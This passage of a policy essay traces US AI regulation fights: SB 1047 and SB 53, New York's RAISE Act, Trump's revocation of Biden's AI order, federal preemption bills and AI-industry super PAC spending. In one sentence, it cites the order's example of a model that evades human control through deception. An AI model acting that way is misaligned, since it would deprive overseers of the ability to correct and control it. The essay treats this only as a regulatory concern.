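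Kohler and Klaus take the veto message more at face value. They think both sides wanted innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how near the dangers were. They attribute much of the bill's failure to its drafting and advise future sponsors to write simpler bills. Martin Casado of a16z had pointed to a political explanation before the Assembly vote, calling the opposition the most bipartisan and broad he had ever seen, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Newsom may well have noticed that opposition from prominent members of his own party made a veto politically safer.

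Astral Codex Ten also uses the stock market to argue that the bill posed little threat to the industry. A prediction market had put the chance of Newsom signing at 33 percent, so a veto should have raised AI stocks by about a third of the damage investors expected from the law. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the overall market. This is decent evidence against predictions of disaster for the largest companies, but not much evidence about privately held startups or OpenAI, whose shares did not trade. Compliance costs of tens of millions of dollars would also be too small to affect Microsoft's stock price noticeably, but large enough to justify hiring a few lobbyists.

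### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Astral Codex Ten doubted that any group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill, arguing that the sponsors had already weakened SB 1047 a great deal and that the industry had ignored their concessions.

Wiener tested this a year later with SB 53, which concerned the same kind of models and catastrophe as SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

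| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Those whose models used more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |
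| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes, for copies under the developer's control | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors | Narrower, mainly for employees who work on catastrophic risks |
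| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. A company must explain how it handles catastrophic risk and follow its stated approach, but the state doesn't decide whether the company's precautions are good enough. Anthropic had proposed something close to this in 2024, but its proposal also included liability after a catastrophe.

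The opposition was much milder. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final votes. OpenAI and Meta preferred federal rules but did not repeat the public fight of the previous summer, and both responded politely when the bill became law. Trade associations still opposed it, and a16z continued to object to state laws on AI development. Ball was at least partly right, because some of the large companies would tolerate a bill once enough had been removed from it.

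The comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53 is the best evidence in the California story for the proposal explanation. The two bills had the same author, subject and rationale, and several of the same sponsors, but SB 53 imposed lighter legal duties and met weaker opposition. If opponents had mainly been reacting to talk of catastrophe, they should have fought both bills about as hard. The comparison is less useful against the commercial explanation, which also predicts that an industry will tolerate a rule that costs it little. SB 53 required little new of leading developers, which were already publishing safety plans of this kind.

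Other things changed between the two bills. On the day of the veto, Newsom named a group of experts that included Li to advise him on AI rules. In a June 2025 report, the group favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so Wiener could present SB 53 as the advice of the governor's own experts, and Newsom would have had trouble rejecting it. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which weakened the argument that a state law would duplicate federal work. The European Union had also begun to ask the largest developers for similar documents. The industry had found other ways to fight regulation, in Congress and through super PACs, so weaker opposition in Sacramento that summer does not necessarily mean it had become less hostile to regulation.

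Like SB 1047, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53, with lower fines and an emphasis on published plans and incident reports. The industry's largest super PAC still opposed the act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

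## The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI

Business groups opposed to SB 1047 argued that California could leave AI safety to Washington because President Biden had already signed an executive order on it. Less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, President Trump revoked that order. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers the president already has, so the next president can cancel it without Congress's approval.

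Besides AI safety, Biden's order dealt with discrimination, labor, privacy, immigration and the government's own software, and Republicans had separate complaints about several of those parts. The revocation was therefore not necessarily a rejection of AI safety.

### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It is 36 pages long in the Federal Register, and the parts that came from concern about catastrophe are mostly in its fourth section. They deal with "dual-use foundation models," which are large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: a model that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, one that automates powerful cyberattacks, and one that evades human control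 through deception. The last of these had long been a distinctive concern of the safety movement.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing such models or intending to. The companies had to disclose any training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model from theft, who held its trained parameters, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which people look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Until official testing guidelines existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, among other things.

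Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

Altman and Bengio had asked the Senate to require licenses, but Biden's order let companies train and release models without permission. A company whose tests revealed a dangerous capability only had to report the result and describe what it had done about it. Open-weight developers had the same duty. The order did not restrict the release of their models, but it required the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits and send the president policy recommendations.

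Two other provisions had a similar purpose. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences. American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful in cyberattacks. This rule built on an order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office.

Most of the remaining pages had little to do with catastrophe:

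- **Civil rights:** The Justice Department would study AI in sentencing, bail and policing, and other agencies would issue guidance on discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits.
- **Labor:** The Labor Department would publish principles for employers on job losses and on surveillance of workers.
- **Privacy:** The White House budget office would review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.
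- **Government use:** Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and take minimum precautions with systems that affect people's rights or safety.
- **Immigration and competition:** The State Department would speed up visas for AI specialists, and agencies would try to stop dominant firms from shutting out smaller ones.

Even some of this had Republican precedents. In December 2020, Trump ordered agencies to use AI in ways that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. The section of Biden's order on government use cites Trump's order.

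### The dispute over emergency powers

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad power over private industry, to make companies report. This quickly became the main Republican complaint. About six weeks after the signing, Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Senator Mike Rounds described concern in his party about the use of the act. An administration official replied that the reports were "an information gathering exercise" and involved no approval process.

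Rounds was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer. But Chatterjee and Bordelon (2024) reported in *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, for Politico, that he saw no national emergency in AI and thought Biden was using the act for something it was not made for. Ted Cruz's staff were looking for ways to change the act to weaken the AI order, and John Thune was working with Cruz and other Republicans to do the same. Americans for Prosperity, a group in Charles Koch's political network, had filed two requests for government records and a lawsuit. NetChoice, a technology trade association, expected the courts to rule against the administration.

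In March 2024, House Republicans held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI." Its chairwoman, Nancy Mace, objected that developers had to tell the government if they were even considering building novel AI systems, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The requirement did cover plans, but only for a few enormous models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a witness, argued that the administration was not using the Defense Production Act to spur production of AI for the government, according to the committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

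The legal objection was reasonable, because Congress passed the act to help the government get supplies it needs, and a duty to report test results is an unusual use of it. But presidents have often stretched the act, and both Trump and Biden invoked it during the Covid pandemic. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also pointed out that Congress had failed to pass even popular technology laws, which left a president with few other ways to act.

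In these early objections, Republicans talked about executive power, innovation and competition with China, and hardly discussed extinction or the people who warned of it. The objections fit the proposal explanation fairly well, because they concentrated on the one part of the order that compelled companies to do anything. They also fit the partisan explanation. *The next big energy fight* (Picon, 2024) reported that Republicans were making much the same complaint about Biden's use of the act for clean energy.

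Years later, the objections came from Democrats. After reports that Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it accepted his terms, two Democratic senators objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had not passed the law for such purposes. Hegseth was not one of the Republicans who had objected in 2024, so this does not show that anyone was hypocritical, but a party's view of emergency powers clearly depends a good deal on who holds them.

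### The promise to repeal it

At a rally in late 2023, within about two months of the order's signing, Trump promised to cancel it. According to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024), he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The order did not deal with social media moderation, apart from its provisions on watermarks and labels for AI-generated content. Trump was therefore connecting the order early on with a dispute over censorship that began long before the pause letter.

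The Republican Party (2024) adopted his promise in its July 2024 platform. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it should be repealed because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. Republicans would instead support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The innovation complaint could apply to the reporting duty, but the left-wing ideas are presumably those in the civil rights section, since tests for biological weapons are not usually considered left-wing. The party declined to explain further when reporters asked. In the platform, the promise directly follows one to end the Democrats' "crackdown" on cryptocurrency.

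Republican voters seem to have liked the order's safety provisions. Defense One cites an Ipsos poll from the fall of 2023 in which more than 70 percent of both parties' supporters backed many of the order's measures, such as standards and tests to make AI systems safe. Republican support was lower for the measures on AI in criminal justice and health care, and for helping skilled immigrants come to the country (39 percent). If the party's leaders had been following their voters, they would have attacked those parts and kept the testing.

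Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the way Biden acted. He told Defense One that the order had "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing bipartisan momentum for a law. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he calls the platform's promise "an unsurprising backlash," though he is describing Republican leaders' reaction to a Democratic president rather than a backlash in public opinion. Some evidence supports his view about momentum, since Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee were reportedly slowing down every AI regulation that came through it by January 2024. But Thierer had opposed the order's main legal tool from the start, and it is far from certain that Congress would have passed anything without the order.

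### Andreessen's and Horowitz's endorsement

The founders of a16z had promised to spend money on the issue well before they chose a candidate. Late in 2023, Ben Horowitz wrote that every penny the firm donated would support candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who did not. The policies he opposed included regulating "math" and computing operations.

The following July, just after the party had adopted its platform, he and Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast. Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, describes their three main arguments for Fortune, and Andreessen added others in later interviews. Their grievances were:

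- **Taxes:** Biden's Treasury proposed an annual tax of 25 percent on the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen said that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay it, and that venture capital would end.
- **AI:** They said the executive order would hand control of AI to a few big companies.
- **Cryptocurrency:** They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the industry case by case, and criticized Biden for vetoing a bill on banks that hold crypto for clients.
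- **Bank accounts:** Andreessen later said that about 30 technology founders had lost theirs in four years.
- **Attitude:** He said that the administration had "seething contempt" for the technology industry, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

The two men ranked these differently. Andreessen called the tax "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard." Horowitz said he was probably most concerned about the precautionary thinking that he believed had destroyed innovation in Europe. AI safety advocacy can be part of the explanation for Horowitz, but it had nothing to do with the tax and very little to do with crypto.

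Their description of the AI order was also very inaccurate. Andreessen said that it would create "an OPEC of AI," comparing it to the oil producers' cartel. But the order let anyone build a large computing cluster as long as they reported it, and it directed agencies to help small businesses and stop collusion by dominant firms. His argument would have fit a licensing requirement better, but the order did not contain one.

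Andreessen had another reason to expect a cartel. He said the founders had met White House officials and told them that regulating AI as a technology would lead to banning kinds of mathematics. In the July podcast, he claimed the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same with mathematics for AI. In November, after the election, he gave the podcast host Joe Rogan a broader account. The Washington Examiner's sympathetic opinion column *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him calling that spring's meetings the most alarming he had ever attended. He said officials had told him not to bother funding AI startups, because the government would allow only two or three companies and would control them. When Rogan asked what a person does after such a meeting, Andreessen answered that you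 endorse Donald Trump.

Sam Altman has denied that he heard any such plan. OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies, so he would have been an obvious person to tell. But he may have gone to different meetings, and it would have embarrassed him to admit that the government had chosen his company as a winner. Andreessen's story is also doubtful, because neither published account names the officials, Andreessen gave two different reasons for the endorsement within five months, and the plan contradicts what Biden had ordered in writing. Perhaps an official predicted that only a few companies would be able to afford frontier models, and Andreessen mistook the prediction for a policy. Even the columnist, who believed Andreessen, admitted that this was one man's perspective and that Rogan asked very few follow-up questions.

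He seems to have been sincerely angry. He had supported Democrats for president in 1996, 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2016, and in 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump. But neither his anger nor his money can explain why Trump first promised to repeal the order, because Trump did so before the meetings and more than half a year before the endorsement.

### The first day of Trump's second term

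Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It is the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump blames the previous administration for diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism." The document mentions AI only in the title of the revoked order.

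A few days before the revocation, the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* predicted less regulation but described Trump's plans as uncertain because of his alliance with Elon Musk. Musk had signed the pause letter and endorsed SB 1047, which made him the closest thing to a safety advocate in Trump's circle. Whatever Musk may have said in private, Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

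Order 14179 replaced it within days. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required AI systems to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. One of them was the special adviser for AI and crypto, a new post whose combination of subjects suited the founders of a16z very well.

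The new order was more measured than the speeches. It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. Trump told the budget office to revise Biden's two memoranda on the government's own use of AI "as necessary," rather than rescind them.

The practical effect was probably also small. When the Republican platform came out, someone at a technology trade association had told reporters that repeal would be mostly "inconsequential" because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. The exception was the continuing duty to report under the Defense Production Act. Losing it mattered to AI safety advocates because it was the only part of the order that required frontier developers to tell the government what they were building.

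### An order without the frontier-model provisions

If Biden had signed the same order without the fourth section's rules for frontier models, Rounds, Cruz and the Koch network would have had no emergency power to object to. Andreessen would have lost his OPEC argument, though he would still have had his complaints about taxes and crypto. The technology lobby might have ignored the order, and without these objections to it, the platform might not have mentioned AI.

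Trump would very likely have revoked the order anyway. It had a section called "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights," which relied on Biden's earlier orders on racial equity and policing, both of which were among the 78 orders Trump revoked. The document revoking them also told agencies to end diversity programs immediately. It is hard to imagine his staff going through Biden's orders for diversity measures and leaving this one alone.

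The administration's later actions point the same way. In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan bias, which he defined as including diversity programs and critical race theory, according to Michigan Public (2025). In his December order against state AI laws, he criticized a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination for causing models to give "false results," according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). These complaints are about civil rights rules, which AI safety advocates had mostly not written.

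It is harder to judge whether Trump would have revoked an order that contained only the frontier-model provisions. The dispute over emergency powers would have remained, and he could still have said that the order hindered innovation. But it would have looked much more like a national security measure, and he left several Biden orders of that kind off the first day's list of revocations. One restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and another, from 2021, tightened cybersecurity rules for the government and its suppliers. The commercial explanation does not easily account for why he left out the investment order, which cost American investors money, but included the AI order, which mostly required reports.

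Trump's revocations also left out the order on AI data centers that Biden had signed six days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans thought the order fit some of their own goals. So Trump did not immediately revoke every AI policy Biden had signed. A policy was more likely to survive if it promised more computing power or was aimed at China, and Order 14110 mostly did neither.

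### What survived, and the Paris speech

Some of the safety work continued. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which had taken on much of the testing Biden ordered, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept evaluating models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The action plan Trump had requested kept federal testing of frontier models for national security risks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The White House planned to revise Biden's AI safety guidelines rather than abolish them. Biden's national security memoranda, including one on AI that Order 14110 had called for, went to the national security adviser for review.

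The administration rejected the word "safety" more firmly than the work it described. A few weeks after the revocation, Vice President Vance went to Paris for the latest of the summits that had begun at Bletchley. He disavowed safety as the theme of such meetings and said he would rather talk about AI's opportunities. His speech supports the alarm explanation more strongly than anything in the two executive orders, because he was objecting to the subject itself when no American rule was under discussion and the summits had produced almost nothing binding. But he had other reasons to dislike the subject, including European regulation of American technology companies, and by then safety was also associated with the administration he had just helped to defeat.

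Leicht argues that AI safety was associated with the Democrats closely enough for Republicans to punish it, but too loosely for Democrats to defend it. He notes that no prominent Democrat campaigned on AI regulation and that the party barely reacted to Vance's speech or to the threat to the institute. He thinks a policy needs voters who care about it, a party that will enact it when it returns to power, or few enough drawbacks that both parties will pass it quietly, and that AI safety had none of these.

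The first half of the argument needs some qualification, because Republicans do not seem to have singled out AI safety to punish it. The list of orders revoked on the first day looks more like a general removal of Biden's policies, in which the safety provisions were revoked because they were in the same order as civil rights provisions. The institute's survival also suggests that officials did not want to destroy everything connected with AI safety.

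The second half of the claim, about Democratic indifference, is stronger, but it only became true after Biden lost power. In early 2024, Democrats in Congress largely defended his treatment of advanced AI as a national emergency, though one Senate aide worried about using the Defense Production Act too heavily. A louder defense in January 2025 would not have saved the order, because Congress gets no vote when a president cancels an executive order. Democratic indifference mattered more afterward, because only Congress could have put the reporting duty into a law that Trump could not revoke by himself.

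Leicht also warned advocates not to expect much from calling their cause "AI security," because Republicans would recognize the same people asking for the same rules. The renamed institute shows that a new name can help when the work costs little and most companies don't mind it. The institute did not have to license anyone or stop a release, so its work was close to the kind of policy that Leicht says both parties can accept quietly. Compulsory reporting had cost companies little more, but it rested on emergency powers and did not have that bipartisan acceptance.

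## Super PACs and the fight over state AI laws

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, the states became the main source of AI law. Opponents of those laws turned to federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws or bars states from making them. Most of the technology industry wants such a rule to set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, rather than a floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

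Some of the same opponents also created super PACs for the 2026 elections to support candidates who wanted one national rule. AI safety advocates then created their own.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition to the moratorium was probably less widespread than the vote suggests. Leicht thinks the tech right gave up on it once it had attracted enough attention to look like a losing cause. After that, senators had little to gain from voting for it.

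By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress did not pass that either, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not cancel any state AI laws, but it made them more expensive for states to keep.

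Colorado soon weakened its 2024 AI act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements." He signed it before any court had ruled on whether the federal government could override the original act, and it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

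The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

The bills in Congress were more of a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it.

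On 23 July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains what it would do:

- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents.
- Developers that also spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
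- The very largest would have to give licensed outside verifiers continuous access to their records.
- The Commerce Department could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws affected. States could keep laws that protect children, general laws such as those on negligence, and rules for businesses that use AI. The bill would override the laws that AI safety advocates had worked hardest to pass, but replace them with something stricter than SB 53. An advocate could reasonably accept that trade, provided the federal law did not become weaker later.

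On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan released an outline that changed the bill's federal standards from a maximum to a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. That is enough to pass the bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

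### The coalition against preemption

CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. A broad limit on state AI laws threatened rules on deepfakes, chatbots for children, hiring and fraud, each of which had its own supporters. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return."

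Preemption would also take power from state politicians, which gave them another reason to object. In November 2026, the National Governors Association, which includes governors of both parties, asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made much the same argument on a panel on 1 December. Complaining about a three-year ban on state rules, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

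These allies did not all want what AI safety advocates wanted. The governors thought the federal government should deal with risks of national and international scope, and Fiefia would let it handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Both could therefore accept a law that ended SB 53 and the RAISE Act but left other state AI laws in place. Fiefia is not hostile to the advocates' ideas, though, since his own Utah bill would require published safety protocols and incident reports. AI safety advocates alone could hardly have produced a 99–1 vote, and the coalition that did could split over a narrower bill.

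The case for preemption is strongest for small companies. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, pointed on the same panel to states that require websites to verify ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so, which makes it hard for a company to comply with both rules. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends mostly on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

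### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Leading the Future, the industry's largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in a Senate primary that she lost, and $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, which showed other politicians that opposing crypto might lose them an election.

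The two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their biggest donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page compiled from federal filings, lists $50 million from their firm, a16z, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. These two sources gave nearly all the money the super PACs disclosed. The next largest named donor, the investor Ron Conway, gave $500,000.

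The lead committee leaves candidate advertising to two groups it funds: Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. A Democratic voter who sees a Think Big advertisement does not learn that the same donors are helping Trump's allies elsewhere. There is also a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors. In October 2026, another super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who supported data centers.

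Few of the advertisements are about AI. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober, an ally of Trump, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant there, said the group was trying to help in a campaign instead of always talking about its own issue. This makes sense if most voters distrust AI, but it makes a win by one of these candidates very weak evidence that voters agree with the donors about AI.

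The network asks candidates to support a single national framework. In April 2026, its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that primary wins had allowed it to expand to more races. Three of its new candidates were running in districts that looked reliably Republican at the time, where the primary usually decides the election.

Leicht predicted that Fairshake's method would work less well for AI. Few voters cared about crypto, so politicians lost nothing by agreeing with Fairshake. Opposing AI companies can win votes, and candidates can advertise that the industry is attacking them. Leicht also correctly predicted that other rich donors would fund the opposing side.

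### Public First and Meta's committees

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Carson said the attempt to repeat the crypto campaign meant "we have to engage" and called Leading the Future "the forcing function." He was unusually direct in saying that AI safety advocates were organizing in response to their opponents.

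Public First has nearly the same structure as its rival. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works alongside three super PACs. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and the third is also called Public First.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, but Anthropic (2026) wrote that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." It is therefore only partly right to call Public First Anthropic's super PAC, as reporters often do. Anthropic had not publicly mentioned any such limit on its first gift until Transformer asked about it in April for *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Transformer argues that, until then, the belief that Anthropic would pay for campaigns had made Public First look stronger than it was. The limit is also less strict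 than it sounds. The nonprofit ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him about AI safeguards, and such an advertisement may not legally count as political activity.

Anthropic probably gave less than half of Public First Action's money, although Scripps News reported in September that it had given half of the group's $80 million. The group had already passed $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's July gift would have brought the total to at least $100 million and the company's share to about 40 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network, but it is much less clear who paid for most of the network's election advertising.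 Leading the Future has been more open about its super PAC donors.

Meta concentrated on the states. State legislatures write most AI laws, so this made sense whether Meta was worried about safety rules or other kinds. It planned to put $20 million into a super PAC in California and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state-level contests elsewhere. By June, it had apparently spent little of this. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, counted $1.9 million from Meta's groups, compared with $26.3 million from Leading the Future and $18.9 million from Public First. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft relied on ordinary corporate committees, which give money to candidates of both parties.

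### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary would practically decide the election.

Think Big attacked Bores over immigration in advertisements and text messages. He had worked at Palantir, a data company that had contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Think Big urged voters to reject his "hypocrisy on ICE." Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of the company's work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder who supported Trump's border policy, had donated to the group attacking him.

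At first, Bores thought the attacks helped him. He said the industry had openly announced that it feared him because he would regulate AI, and called this "nothing but a benefit so far." Anthropic employees had given his campaign $168,500 by early 2026, and Public First later spent heavily for him, but he lost in June.

A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. Filings show $8.2 million in spending by Leading the Future, which matches the article. The $15 million figure is probably a little too high, or includes money that does not count as direct campaign spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together had reported spending $21.3 million for or against Bores, which leaves about $13 million on his side.

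By either figure, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, so his defeat is hard to attribute to the industry's spending alone. Attacks can still hurt a candidate more than praise helps, particularly in a primary where the candidates agree about most things. But voters also had reasons unrelated to AI to choose someone else. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

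The defeat may have hurt the winning side more than it helped. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers attributed to anger at the super PACs. The organizers had an obvious reason to say so, but OpenAI's employees also complained strongly about Brockman's role. The same month, activists founded another pro-regulation super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, to fight industry groups such as Leading the Future.

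Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also ran for Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing a TechCrunch report, says Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. He won in November. Leading the Future's filings show almost no spending against any candidate except Bores. If the network's main aim had been to keep AI safety legislators out of Congress, Wiener would have been at least as obvious a target, though its strategists may have thought he was too likely to win.

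### Claims and federal filings

Published figures for Leading the Future range from $27 million to $140 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Amount | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | The network's own announcement | Money raised by or promised to all its groups, including the nonprofit |
| $80.8 million | Filings compiled by Citation Needed | Money its super PACs reported raising |
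| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Spending on the midterms, apparently including more than federal candidates |
| $37.3 million | Filings compiled by Citation Needed | Direct spending for or against federal candidates |
| $27.4 million | TechCrunch, relayed by UA.News | Spending on primaries |

The biggest gap is between the cash the network claimed and the cash it reported. It said it had $70 million at the start of 2026, according to NOTUS, but Leading the Future's first-quarter filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists the lead committee's cash on 1 January as $39.3 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the committee had also sent $5 million to each of its two party affiliates in December. Even if the affiliates had saved all of it, about $20 million of the claimed cash must have been elsewhere, most likely in the nonprofit.

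Some of the $140 million may never have arrived. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes the money as raised, but NDTV Profit describes it as committed. Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million gift.

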